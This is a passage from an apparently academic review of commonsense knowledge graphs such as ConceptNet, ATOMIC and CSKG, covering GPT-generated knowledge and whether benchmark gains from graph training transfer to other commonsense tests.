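Workers judged 91.7% of COMET's ConceptNet triples correct. They accepted 77.5% of its ATOMIC entries, compared with 86.2% of the entries that people wrote. COMET's scores here are for its single best ending. When it wrote ten endings for each ATOMIC prompt, workers accepted about 56% of them.

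Of the ConceptNet triples that COMET wrote, 59.25% were not in the training data, but only 3.75% ended in a phrase that the training data lacked. COMET therefore mostly made new links between concepts that ConceptNet already had. Some of the new triples were near copies of training triples, such as (doctor, CapableOf, save life), where the training data had "save person life". Others were new facts, such as (driftwood, AtLocation, beach).

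Some of those facts clearly came from GPT's pretraining. The only training triple about mangoes was (mango, UsedFor, salsa), yet COMET generated (mango, IsA, fruit). A version trained on ConceptNet alone generated (mango, IsA, spice).

The 91.7% is probably too high, because the prompts came from the same 1,200 high-weight triples that Jastrzębski and colleagues had found were mostly rewordings. Bosselut and colleagues also checked the output with Li and colleagues' scoring model, which accepted 95.25% of it. This check adds little, because that model's 92.5% accuracy was measured on the same easy test.

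A later experiment used a stricter split, in which no start phrase appeared in both the training and test data. On that split, COMET's accuracy on ConceptNet was about 75%, even with stronger language models. The raters could also decline to judge a triple, and did so for about 6% of them, so the split may not explain the whole drop.

### ATOMIC 2020 and the case for what a graph should contain

Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) ran the stricter experiment in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*. They argue that no hand-made graph will ever cover every situation a program meets, so people should use a graph to teach language models to produce knowledge. Its makers should therefore concentrate on facts that the models can't already supply. On this view, workers shouldn't spend time recording that a mango is a fruit, because text often states such things.

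The ATOMIC 2020 graph has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. It contains the original ATOMIC and about 172,000 of ConceptNet's 3.4 million English triples. The ConceptNet selection excludes synonyms, categories and RelatedTo, along with any triple whose weight is 0.5 or less, because a pilot check found those low-weight triples unreliable.

The two largest additions are the new relations ObjectUse and HinderedBy. ObjectUse has about 166,000 triples, including odd but feasible uses, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. HinderedBy has about 107,000 triples about what could stop an event, such as an allergy that prevents someone from adopting a cat. This relation comes closest to supplying the conditions missing from ConceptNet. It could in principle record that an open cup is a reason not to put coffee in a bag.

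Workers rated 3,000 random triples from each of four graphs. Hwang and colleagues then compared how well language models completed triples, using GPT-2 XL with no training on the graph and BART, a smaller model better suited to the task, after fine-tuning on it.

| Graph | Entry accuracy | GPT-2 XL without training | BART trained on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 91.3% | 36.6% | 84.5% |
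| ConceptNet, everyday part | 88.6% | 50.3% | 75.5% |
| ATOMIC | 88.5% | 38.3% | 83.1% |
| TransOMCS | 41.7% | 28.7% | 23.8% |

Training on TransOMCS, which software extracted from parsed text, didn't help, so the accuracy of the examples seems to matter more than their number.

The next table gives mutual coverage, the share of one graph's triples that also appear in another.

| Triples from | Also in ATOMIC 2020 | Also in ConceptNet | Also in ATOMIC | Also in TransOMCS |
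|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | | 8.9% | 60.1% | 1.3% |
| ConceptNet | 47.8% | | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| ATOMIC | 100% | 0.1% | | 0.0% |
| TransOMCS | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% | |

ATOMIC and ConceptNet barely overlap, as expected, since ATOMIC is about people's behaviour and ConceptNet is about objects. TransOMCS uses the same relations as ConceptNet and is far larger, but it contains only 7.6% of ConceptNet's triples. ATOMIC 2020 contains 47.8%, mostly because its makers copied them from ConceptNet. These comparisons counted only triples whose words matched after light clean-up, so the true overlaps are somewhat larger.

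ATOMIC 2020 filled some gaps better than others. About 69% of its triples use the nine social relations from ATOMIC. It has 5,617 HasProperty triples, fewer than ConceptNet's roughly 9,000 edges about qualities. It has no relation for comparisons or amounts.

Hwang and colleagues' best evidence for their argument is the HinderedBy relation. Raters found only 1.3% of GPT-2 XL's 378 answers plausible, compared with 85% for BART after it was trained on the graph. But the test words and objects did not appear in that training, so BART must have learned about them from ordinary text. Hwang and colleagues concede this, and suggest that the training may teach a model to express what it has already stored. If that is right, the graph supplied a format and some examples, and a more capable model might need only the examples. GPT-3, which got a few examples in its prompt and no training on the graph,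 scored 73.0% on ATOMIC 2020, about twice GPT-2 XL's score. A graph built to hold what language models don't know can also become outdated when a newer model is released.

### Merging seven graphs

Combining existing sources takes less work than collecting new facts. *CSKG* (Ilievski, Szekely and Zhang, 2020) merged ConceptNet with ATOMIC, everyday facts from Wikidata, the labelled-image database Visual Genome, and three dictionaries of word meanings and situations. In one example, a woman sits down at a piano on stage. ConceptNet records that pianos have keys, while ATOMIC records that a person has to sit down and reach for the keys before playing.

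The hard part of merging the graphs was deciding which nodes meant the same thing. A program proposed about 112,000 matches between WordNet and Wikidata, and 17 students checked them and kept 57,145, about half. Even so, the merged graph has 18 separate nodes labelled "scene", and it keeps three ConceptNet nodes for caffeine, one of them misspelled.

CSKG has 2.2 million nodes and 6.0 million edges, and 3.4 million of the edges come from ConceptNet. About 55% of all the edges are still RelatedTo, Synonym or Antonym, which cover word meanings and loose association.

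A program searching for triples that link questions to answers found about three times as many in CSKG as in ConceptNet alone for questions about physical tasks, and 1.6 times as many for CommonsenseQA. These counts include triples that link a question to its wrong answers. In one CommonsenseQA question, Bob the lizard lives in a warm, wet place, and the answer is "tropical rainforest". ConceptNet already had an edge from lizards to rainforests. CSKG added that "tropical" is a kind of place and that water may be tropical, but it still lacked the fact that rainforests are warm.

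### GPT-3 as the author, with a filter

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) went further than COMET by having a language model write a whole graph. They gave GPT-3 ten sample events at a time, drawn from 100 good ones in ATOMIC 2020, and it wrote 165,000 new events. For each event and each of seven relations, a smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten endings. The prompts put each relation into words, such as "For this to happen, X needed to" for xNeed. Using ordinary first names in place of "PersonX" improved the results.

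GPT-3 generated 6.46 million triples, called ATOMIC-10x, for about \$6,000. West and colleagues estimate that the 609,000 comparable triples written by people cost about \$40,000. Raters accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's triples and 86.8% of the human ones.

To close this gap, the team trained a filter, which they call a critic. People marked 10,000 of the triples as acceptable or not, and a RoBERTa model learned to predict their verdicts. The filtered graph keeps only triples that score above a chosen cut-off:

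| Version | Triples | Accepted by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| GPT-3, no filter | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| GPT-3, mildest filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| GPT-3, middle filters | 4.4 million | 91.5% |
| | 3.0 million | 95.3% |
| GPT-3, strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

The filter catches events that make little sense, such as "PersonX has a fire in the bath", and endings that contradict the event, as when X can't find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. The strictest version discards four million triples, and judging by the acceptance rates, about two thirds of them would have passed the raters.

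ATOMIC-10x adds many new events, but all seven of its relations come from ATOMIC 2020, and West and colleagues leave physical facts and time to later work. The variety of endings differs by relation. The million or so HinderedBy triples have about 874,000 different endings, but the million xReact triples, which describe how someone feels, have only about 2,000. The 62,000 human-written xReact triples have about 12,000 different endings.

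The graph also conflicts with Hwang and colleagues' argument, since GPT-3 wrote it and it can't contain anything GPT-3 was unable to produce. Its value lies in the filtering and in its use for training smaller models. GPT-2 XL wrote acceptable endings 87.5% of the time after training on the most strictly filtered version and 81.5% after training on the human triples, while GPT-3 itself did so 73.3% of the time. The benefit for answering questions was smaller. *CAR* (2023) reports only marginal improvements on five question sets from adding ATOMIC-10x, even after strict filtering.

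### Generated knowledge in 2025 and 2026

The largest automatically built graphs are now far larger than all of these. *AutoSchemaKG* (2025) describes a family of graphs, with billions of triples, that language models extracted from web-scale text. Its reported gains are in subjects such as history, law and medicine, which depend mostly on stated facts. By contrast, Chaudhri and colleagues report that robot builders still have to assemble everyday knowledge separately for each project.

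A model can also write a few relevant facts for each question without storing them. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) tests this on SNLI and ANLI, two sets of sentence pairs in which a program judges whether one sentence follows from the other. It reports the share of correct statements minus the share of wrong ones, which was +28 points on SNLI and +14 on ANLI for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and −12 and −25 for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. If every statement was either right or wrong, about 64% of gpt-oss's statements were right on SNLI and about 57% on ANLI. That is well below the accuracy of the filtered graphs, but these statements had to fit particular sentences, which is harder than writing any true fact.

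Unlike ConceptNet, the most recent substantial generated graph records where each fact holds and the order in which steps happen. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write if-then statements about daily life in China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt. The statements cover 65 subtopics, including weddings, meals and traditional games. Over three rounds, GPT-4o then broke statements into intermediate steps and added what happens next. When a new action closely resembled an existing one, the program reused the existing one, which connected the chains. The graph has 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the countries' own languages.

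Two native speakers per country judged whether each statement was correct, whether it was specific to the country, and whether whole chains made sense:

| Country and language | Correct | Specific to the country | Chain makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 96.6% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
| China, English | 86.9% | 80.8% | 70.2% |
| China, Chinese | 85.2% | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| Egypt, English | 89.2% | 56.9% | 96.1% |
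| Egypt, Arabic | 82.8% | 13.4% | 89.9% |
| Japan, English | 88.3% | 72.7% | 42.9% |
| Japan, Japanese | 83.4% | 55.9% | 63.9% |
| Indonesia, English | 81.0% | 40.0% | 72.2% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 70.7% | 42.1% | 73.9% |

Most of the statements are correct, at rates close to those of the hand-made graphs. The local knowledge is patchier. Only about one in seven of the Arabic statements about Egypt was specific to Egypt, and the rest would be just as true elsewhere. Tonga and colleagues conclude that English is better for extracting such knowledge, and it scored higher in nine of the twelve comparisons. But the Japanese chains made sense much more often in Japanese than in English, and Indonesian scored slightly higher on two of the three measures. With two judges per country, the smaller differences may not mean much.

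## Whether the gains carry over to other tests

Workers wrote the CommonsenseQA questions from ConceptNet, so a higher score on that test can't show whether the graph helps a system work out everyday facts or only helps it answer questions based on the graph.

### What would count as transfer

CommonsenseQA's questions were written from ConceptNet, so a system that uses the graph may score higher only because the graph contains clues to how the questions were made. In that case, the gain should mostly vanish on tests built from other sources. If ConceptNet improves everyday reasoning, the gain should transfer to those tests, at least where they require the kinds of facts the graph holds.

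Researchers can also leave some types of relations out of training. If a model trained on what things are for, but not on where they are, has learned something general, it should still get better at questions about places. A real gain should also hold when questions are reworded, since a fact about umbrellas doesn't depend on how someone phrases the question.

A model may improve on an unrelated test because the extra training made it better at multiple-choice questions, rather than because it learned facts from ConceptNet. Ruling this out requires a control, such as training on a different graph or on the same facts in another form.

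### Turning triples into practice questions

Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, trained language models on questions that a program generated from knowledge graphs. They then evaluated the models on five tests without training them on any of those tests, a method called zero-shot evaluation.

The program turns a triple into a sentence and removes the ending, which becomes the answer. For example, (losing weight, UsedFor, being healthier) becomes "losing weight is for", with "being healthier" as the answer. For wrong options, it uses the endings of two other triples with the same relation, here "embedded software" and "buying things in store". It skips triples whose first term shares a main word with the question, and any ending that the graph lists as a correct answer.

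One set of about 535,000 training questions came from ATOMIC, the graph of if-then statements about people. Another 157,000 came from ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata together, with some extra wrong options from Visual Genome.

To score an option, the model reads it together with the question, hides one word at a time and measures how improbable each hidden word is:

$$S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid \text{all the other words})$$

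Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ words, and the option with the lowest score wins. Training then makes this sum small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\neq y}\max(0,\ \eta + S_y - S_i)$$

$S_y$ is the right option's score, $m$ is the number of options, and $\eta$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the right option beats every wrong one by the margin. (The paper prints $S_y$ and $S_i$ with their signs the other way round, which would train the model to prefer wrong answers. This is presumably a misprint.)

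Two of the five tests come from the graphs: CommonsenseQA from ConceptNet, and Social IQA, which covers people's motives and reactions, from ATOMIC. The other three have separate origins. In Physical IQA, the model picks the sensible way to do something, such as whether to use dryer sheets or bed sheets to rub soap scum off a shower door. In Abductive NLI, it reads the beginning and end of a short story and picks which of two explanations fits. In WinoGrande, it works out what a pronoun refers to.

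The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, averaged over three runs where it trained on graph questions:

| Test | No added training | ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata | ATOMIC | All the graphs | Trained on the test itself | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 45.0% | 67.9% | 64.2% | 67.4% | 78.5% | 88.9% |
| Social IQA | 47.3% | 54.8% | 63.1% | 63.2% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| Physical IQA | 67.6% | 72.0% | 72.1% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 94.9% |
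| Abductive NLI | 65.5% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 70.5% | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| WinoGrande | 57.5% | 59.4% | 59.6% | 60.9% | 79.3% | 94.1% |

Some of the gain carried over to other tests, but how much depended on the language model. Questions from the three concept graphs added 22.9 points on CommonsenseQA, about 4.5 each on Physical IQA and Abductive NLI, and 1.9 on WinoGrande. With GPT-2, the same questions added 4.8 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.8 on Abductive NLI, and accuracy on Physical IQA and WinoGrande fell slightly.

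### Facts or practice at choosing

Ma and colleagues also ran a control. They gave RoBERTa the same questions with only the right answers attached, as plain sentences, and trained it to fill in hidden words. This presents the same facts but gives no practice at choosing between options. The table compares the change in accuracy, in points, from the two kinds of training:

| Test | Concept graphs as sentences | Concept graphs as questions | ATOMIC as sentences | ATOMIC as questions |
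|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | +12.3 | +22.9 | −1.2 | +19.2 |
| Social IQA | +2.0 | +7.5 | +6.6 | +15.8 |
| Physical IQA | −0.4 | +4.4 | −1.8 | +4.5 |
| Abductive NLI | −0.2 | +4.5 | −2.6 | +5.3 |
| WinoGrande | +1.9 | +1.9 | −2.0 | +2.1 |

When the model was trained on the facts as plain sentences, each set helped mainly on the test built from the same graph. On Physical IQA and Abductive NLI, the model improved only when it practised choosing between answers. Ma and colleagues rightly conclude that keeping the structure of the task helps, but the result also suggests that much of what carried over to other tests was not knowledge of the facts. The comparison isn't a perfect control, since a model may learn facts better when it has to tell them from wrong ones.

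*Self-supervised Knowledge Triplet Learning for Zero-shot Question Answering* (2020) trained models to predict the missing part of a triple from the other two. Ma and colleagues list the method's CommonsenseQA score as 38.8% after training on the volunteer-written sentences behind ConceptNet, lower than the score of RoBERTa-large with no added training.

### One graph at a time

The concept set mixes three graphs, so it can't isolate ConceptNet. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2022), in *Modularized Transfer Learning with Multiple Knowledge Graphs for Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning*, trained RoBERTa-large on questions from each graph separately, with nearly the same method:

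| Test | No added training | ConceptNet | WordNet | Wikidata | ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 45.0% | 68.5% | 61.4% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Social IQA | 47.3% | 54.6% | 53.5% | 53.7% | 63.2% |
| Physical IQA | 67.6% | 72.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 72.2% |
| Abductive NLI | 65.5% | 67.9% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| WinoGrande | 57.5% | 58.6% | 58.9% | 58.6% | 60.5% |

WordNet makes a useful control because it is mostly a dictionary. One of its practice questions asks what princewood is part of, and the answer is the plant genus Cordia. Training on questions like this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 16.4 points. Hardly any of that gain can come from learning about everyday life, so the model must have mostly learned how to use knowledge it already had.

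ConceptNet beat WordNet by 7.1 points on CommonsenseQA. On the other four tests, its lead was 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and −0.3 points. These figures come from a single training run per graph, and differences of a point or less could easily be chance. ConceptNet's advantage over WordNet therefore appears almost entirely on CommonsenseQA, whose questions were written from ConceptNet.

The 7.1-point gain may not all come from knowledge either. By the rough formula given earlier, a system at 61.4% would rise to 68.0% if it could rule out the option workers invented, which is close to the 68.5% reached with ConceptNet training. The match may be a coincidence, because the model had no graph to consult during the test. To rule out that option, it would have had to remember which of some 364,000 training triples it had seen.

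Kim and colleagues' main system gives another way to isolate ConceptNet's effect. It trains a separate small add-on module, called an adapter, for each graph, so that training on one graph doesn't overwrite what the system learned from another. It then trains a layer that combines the adapters. With adapters for ATOMIC and WordNet, the system averaged 67.8% over the five tests. Adding ConceptNet raised the average to 68.4%, with gains of 1.2 points on CommonsenseQA and between 0 and 0.9 on the others.

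### What the wrong options teach

On CommonsenseQA, closely related distractors make the questions hard, so Ma and colleagues expected that harder wrong options would also make better practice. They compared random selection with three alternatives on questions from the concept graphs:

| Wrong options | CommonsenseQA | Social IQA | Physical IQA | Abductive NLI | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
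| Random | 67.9% | 54.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| Similar to the right answer | 68.5% | 53.8% | 72.7% | 69.5% | 60.7% |
| Similar to the question | 60.9% | 47.0% | 69.6% | 68.3% | 59.0% |
| Random, then keep only the hardest questions | 64.7% | 50.1% | 72.0% | 69.7% | 59.4% |

Choosing the wrong options at random worked about as well as any other method. When the wrong options resembled the question, the model could learn to pick whichever option resembled it least, which fails on real tests. Keeping only the hardest questions also failed, since many were hard because an option marked wrong was also right, but the graph had no triple for it. Training on ATOMIC's questions filtered this way gave 46.4% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, barely above the score with no added training.

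Even the unfiltered questions were often faulty. Five researchers answered a sample of 100 and agreed with the answer key about 80% of the time. One question began "A person can", and its options were "cost several thousand dollars", "express boredom" and "check the snow level". Ma and colleagues count all three as valid.

Zhang, Ilievski and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Zero-shot Adaptation with Commonsense Knowledge*, found that this kind of training helps most on questions with short answers and dissimilar options. The generated training questions share these features, which is more evidence that the model learns a format.

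### Training on one kind of fact

Ilievski and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on one kind of knowledge at a time, which comes close to holding relations back. Places are the best case, since AtLocation seeded nearly half of CommonsenseQA. Training only on facts about places gave 63.3%. Training only on uses and abilities, most of which come from ConceptNet, gave 67.4%, slightly more than training on everything (66.2%). Training only on questions built from synonyms and similar words gave 61.4%.

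The model therefore didn't need to see a relation to improve on questions written from it, which is evidence against it just memorizing the seed triples. But synonyms alone gave a gain of 16.4 points, so practice at choosing answers explains the improvement at least as well as general knowledge of the world does.

Social IQA gave a different result. The model improved little on questions about why someone did something, or what they needed to do first, unless it had trained on the matching kind of fact. The gain there does seem to come from the content of the facts, but those facts are from ATOMIC, the same graph that Social IQA's questions came from.

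### Matching the graph to the test

Several of these researchers argue that a graph helps when its facts match the questions. Ilievski and colleagues draw this conclusion in their paper on the merged graph CSKG and add that no single source is enough for every test. The idea goes back to a 2019 paper by Ma, Francis and colleagues, *Towards Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering*, in which they ran the same system with ConceptNet and ATOMIC on two tests.

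The two tests were CommonsenseQA and DREAM, which has 10,197 questions about short dialogues from exams in English as a foreign language. In one dialogue, a woman says she drives sixty miles to work but the road is good, and the question asks how she feels about the drive. DREAM's creators estimate that 34% of the questions need common sense.

The system used BERT and compared the answer options with one another. For each option, a program looked for ConceptNet triples linking it to the question or dialogue and wrote them out as phrases, which the network combined with the text. In a separate experiment, BERT was first trained on 930,000 of the volunteers' original sentences.

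| System | CommonsenseQA, validation | DREAM, test |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 64.1% | 69.8% |
| With ConceptNet triples | 67.3% | 69.6% |
| With ATOMIC statements | | 70.1% |
| Trained first on the volunteers' sentences | 65.2% | 62.6% |
| Trained first on ATOMIC | 61.2% | 58.8% |

ConceptNet's triples raised the score by 3.2 points on the test written from ConceptNet but did not raise it on the other test. Training on the volunteers' sentences lowered the DREAM score by 7.2 points.

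One CommonsenseQA question suggests why the gains may not carry over to DREAM. It asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and the answer is a bank. The program found an AtLocation edge from the revolving door to every option: bank, library, store, mall and New York. The only triple that distinguished the bank from the other options linked it to security. Ma, Francis and colleagues remark that their search had recovered the part of ConceptNet the question came from. DREAM dialogues were not built from ConceptNet, so the search cannot do the same for them.

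They found gains for all eight seed relations they checked, from 1.0 point for CapableOf to 11.1 for Desires, though the Desires gain is only three questions out of 27. They also say that the graphs helped on the DREAM questions that need common sense. This is plausible for ATOMIC, with ten more right answers out of 196, but the net gain for ConceptNet was three.

Their conclusion that outside knowledge helps only when it fits the questions is reasonable, but the two clearest cases of a good match, ConceptNet with CommonsenseQA and ATOMIC with Social IQA, are also the cases where the test was built from the graph. On the three unrelated tests in the 2020 study, models using the concept graphs and models using ATOMIC scored within a point of each other. If a good match helped even when the test was not built from the graph, ConceptNet should beat ATOMIC on Physical IQA, because it covers objects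 and their uses. In Kim and colleagues' runs, ConceptNet beat ATOMIC there by only 0.4 points.

### When the model also trains on the test

In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) tested what a graph adds when a model has plenty of training questions, whereas the zero-shot studies used none. They trained T5-large, a Google language model with 770 million parameters, on six commonsense tests. In some runs, they also trained it to complete triples from ConceptNet or ATOMIC.

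ConceptNet changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +0.5 points, and the average change over the six tests was almost zero. ATOMIC's largest gains were 1.2 points each, on Social IQA and WinoGrande. Lourie and colleagues suggest that completing a triple may be too different from choosing an answer.

Lourie and colleagues also report that commonsense question sets transfer well to one another while graphs do not, but the comparison is not quite fair. The question sets did well when the model trained on them first and then on the target test, which added as much as 2.0 points. They tried the graphs only with a weaker recipe, training on everything at once. Under that recipe, the other question sets also lowered accuracy on three of the six tests, including a drop of 4.9 points on WinoGrande. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that training on the graph first might give a different result.

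Training on other question sets did help with CommonsenseQA. When the model also trained on the six sets, it needed about 5,000 CommonsenseQA training questions to match the performance it otherwise reached with 10,000. A larger version, Unicorn, scored 79.3% on CommonsenseQA without looking anything up in ConceptNet. That was about level with UnifiedQA and above the graph networks.

### How far accuracy falls from one test to another

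If fine-tuning taught common sense, a model that had trained on one commonsense test should do well on the next. Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, checked this with a system that combines several RoBERTa models. They fine-tuned it on one of five tests and ran it on the other four. CommonsenseQA was not among them, and the system did not use a graph. They measured the performance loss as

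$$PL = \frac{Acc_{\text{in}} - Acc_{\text{out}}}{Acc_{\text{in}}}$$

where $Acc_{\text{in}}$ is the accuracy after training on the same test and $Acc_{\text{out}}$ is the accuracy after training on a different one. Accuracy fell in all 20 pairings, by between 7.1% and 56.7% of its original value.

Kejriwal and Shen were surprised that Physical IQA, a narrow test, had some of the smallest losses. Part of the reason is that Physical IQA has two options, so a model that guesses still gets 50%, and the loss can hardly exceed 34%, compared with up to 75% on a five-option test. On average, the models kept about 70% of their advantage over guessing on Physical IQA, a little over half on Abductive NLI and HellaSwag, 41% on Social IQA and 36% on the Cyc test.

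The next table compares these results with scores from the studies above, both with no added training and with ConceptNet practice questions. HellaSwag questions are about what happens next in an everyday scene, and the Cyc test covers general knowledge.

| Test | Trained on itself | Trained on one other test | No added training | ConceptNet practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive NLI | 81.9% | 62.8–68.8% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
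| Physical IQA | 75.6% | 62.8–70.2% | 67.6% | 72.6% |
| Social IQA | 76.9% | 49.3–53.1% | 47.3% | 54.6% |
| HellaSwag | 83.5% | 49.0–61.1% | | |
| Cyc test | 81.1% | 35.1–50.8% | | |

A model trained on questions generated from ConceptNet scored slightly higher on Physical IQA and Social IQA than models trained on any human-written test other than the one being scored, and about as high on Abductive NLI. The comparison is loose, because the teams scored answer options differently and Kejriwal and Shen combined several models. If it holds, training on graph questions slightly reduces the drop in performance between tests. Most of the drop remains. Training on ConceptNet questions closed part of the gap between RoBERTa-large with no added training and the same model trained on the test itself: 70% on CommonsenseQA, 43% on Physical IQA, 25% on Social IQA, 12% on Abductive NLI and 5% on WinoGrande.

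Kejriwal and Shen attribute the losses to quirks of the individual test sets. They found questions that a model answered correctly after training on the same test, while all four models trained on other tests chose the same wrong answer. This could happen if a test's right answers share a style that a model can learn only from that test's training questions.

### OpenBookQA as a transfer test

MHGRN's gain on OpenBookQA can't be a transfer of facts from ConceptNet, because the model kept almost all of that gain after Raman and colleagues deleted nearly every edge in the graph. The gains on OpenBookQA had looked like the best evidence for transfer because that test's questions did not come from ConceptNet.

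The deletion result covers two systems built on BERT-base. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on the simple edge counters, where it would be more informative. It would take little compute to train a counter on OpenBookQA with a scrambled graph and check whether it still improves on RoBERTa alone. Until someone does this, the OpenBookQA scores are weak evidence that the gains transfer.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

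Recent work mostly tests ConceptNet on the same two benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) evaluates KnowGPT with ConceptNet on both, but switches to a medical graph for medical exam questions. The switch is sensible, but it leaves ConceptNet untested on questions far from its own subject matter. *What Survives a Loop?* (November 2026) turns graph facts into multiple-choice practice, much as Ma and colleagues did, but then fine-tunes the model on CommonsenseQA. A later gain on CommonsenseQA could reflect either everyday knowledge or familiarity with the source of its questions.

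The effect of rewording test questions has been studied more, though not for systems that use a graph. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 language models on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA and on a revised version of each. Two of the revisions paraphrase the questions and two remove faulty ones. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the revised tests as on the originals, except on the paraphrased WinoGrande. Wording can therefore matter a good deal on at least one of the tests that Ma and colleagues used to measure transfer.

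Gevers and Daelemans then compared the scores with results on eight other tasks that rely on unstated knowledge, after allowing for model size and general ability. The commonsense scores consistently helped to predict results on two of them, tracking what a person wrongly believes and judging whether events in a story are physically possible. They did little to predict how well models recognized sarcasm or emotions. Tests of social knowledge did not predict social tasks especially well, and the same was true of physical tests and physical tasks.

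Some of the eight tasks have as few as 31 questions, and the study used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, well behind the best models of late 2026. Still, the result makes the transfer found in the graph studies less valuable. A gain of a few points on another test, such as Physical IQA or Social IQA, is only weak evidence of better everyday reasoning outside that test.

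## Large language models with and without the graph, 2019 to 2026

A graph can help a language model only with facts that the model lacks or fails to use. The gains from adding a graph on CommonsenseQA generally shrank as language models got stronger, possibly because the newer models had already learned ConceptNet's facts from ordinary text. Researchers began testing whether language models had learned such facts in this way in 2019.

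### Filling in ConceptNet's blanks

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested language models on sentences with a missing word. For each ConceptNet triple, a program found one of the volunteers' original sentences that contained both concepts and hid the end concept, as in "Joke would make you want to ___". With no training on the task, the language model ranked about 21,000 words by how well each filled the gap. It scored a point only if it ranked the hidden word first.

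The ConceptNet part of this test, LAMA, has 11,458 facts covering 16 relations. It includes only facts that end in a single word, so it leaves out endings such as "go to a store". BERT-large got 19.2% right and BERT-base 15.6%. Four other models scored between 3.6% and 6.2%, about the same as the 4.8% for a baseline that gave the most common answers for each relation.

Many of BERT-large's mistakes were sensible answers. Petroni and colleagues print ten randomly chosen ConceptNet items, and the model's first choice matched the hidden word in only one ("Ravens can fly"). The answers marked wrong included that birds have wings (the hidden word was "feathers"), that a pond is for swimming ("fish"), and that people celebrate because they are happy ("alive"). ConceptNet's documentation itself uses birds and wings as an example of HasA. The scoring does not penalize the model for other answers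 that the data lists as true, but ConceptNet lists only a small share of the true answers, so many good guesses still count as errors. Petroni and colleagues call their scores a lower bound for a different reason, which is that another wording might have produced the right word.

Other evidence suggests that the scores are too high. A model can fill a gap correctly because two words often occur together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, a 2019 paper, tested this by adding "not" to the sentences, and by putting a misleading word in front of sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly, such as "Talk? Birds can ___". The paper's subtitle, "Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly", illustrates the resulting errors.

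Training on other knowledge graphs did not raise the ConceptNet score. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists 18.7% and 17.6% for two versions of KEPLER, which learns from text and a graph together, and 10.7% for another such model, KALM. The models differ in size and vocabulary, so they can be compared only roughly with BERT-large. One likely reason for the low scores is that such training concentrates on named people and places. *Entities as Experts* (2020) notes that ConceptNet's answers are mostly words like "fly", "cry" and "happy", and reports that hiding names during training made a model much worse at supplying such words.

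Scores are much higher when raters judge whole phrases than when a test requires an exact word. In the ATOMIC 2020 study, raters accepted about half of the endings that GPT-2 XL, without fine-tuning, wrote for ConceptNet triples. Nobody seems to have published a score on the ConceptNet items for the strongest models of 2026, and an exact-word test would not reveal much about them.

### Background facts that a model writes itself

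A language model that already holds the facts could write down the relevant ones before answering. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried this with two models in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*. The first, GPT-3, read five sample questions, each with a helpful statement, and then wrote up to 20 statements about a new question. The sample statements give premises but not the answer. For a question about how many wings penguins have, a good statement is that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird, rather than that penguins have two wings.

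The second model then answers the question once without help and once with each statement. The final answer is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{0\le m\le M}\ p(a \mid q_m)$$

where $q_0$ is the question alone, $q_m$ is the question with the $m$-th statement in front, $M$ is the number of statements, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to option $a$. A single statement that makes the model very confident therefore decides the answer, even if the other 19 point elsewhere.

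Liu and colleagues had T5 and UnifiedQA answer CommonsenseQA's 1,221 validation questions. The 11-billion-parameter version of T5 had no training on CommonsenseQA, while UnifiedQA, which is built on T5, had been fine-tuned on it.

| Text added to the question | T5, no training | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.89% | 85.18% |
| Unrelated sentences by GPT-3 | 21.79% | 85.42% |
| GPT-3's continuations of the question | 42.51% | 85.34% |
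| GPT-3's background statements | 47.26% | 85.34% |
| GPT-3's direct answers | 51.84% | 84.93% |

The statements raised T5's score by 7.4 points, or about 90 questions. UnifiedQA gained two questions from the statements and three from unrelated sentences, so the method had no measurable effect on the stronger system.

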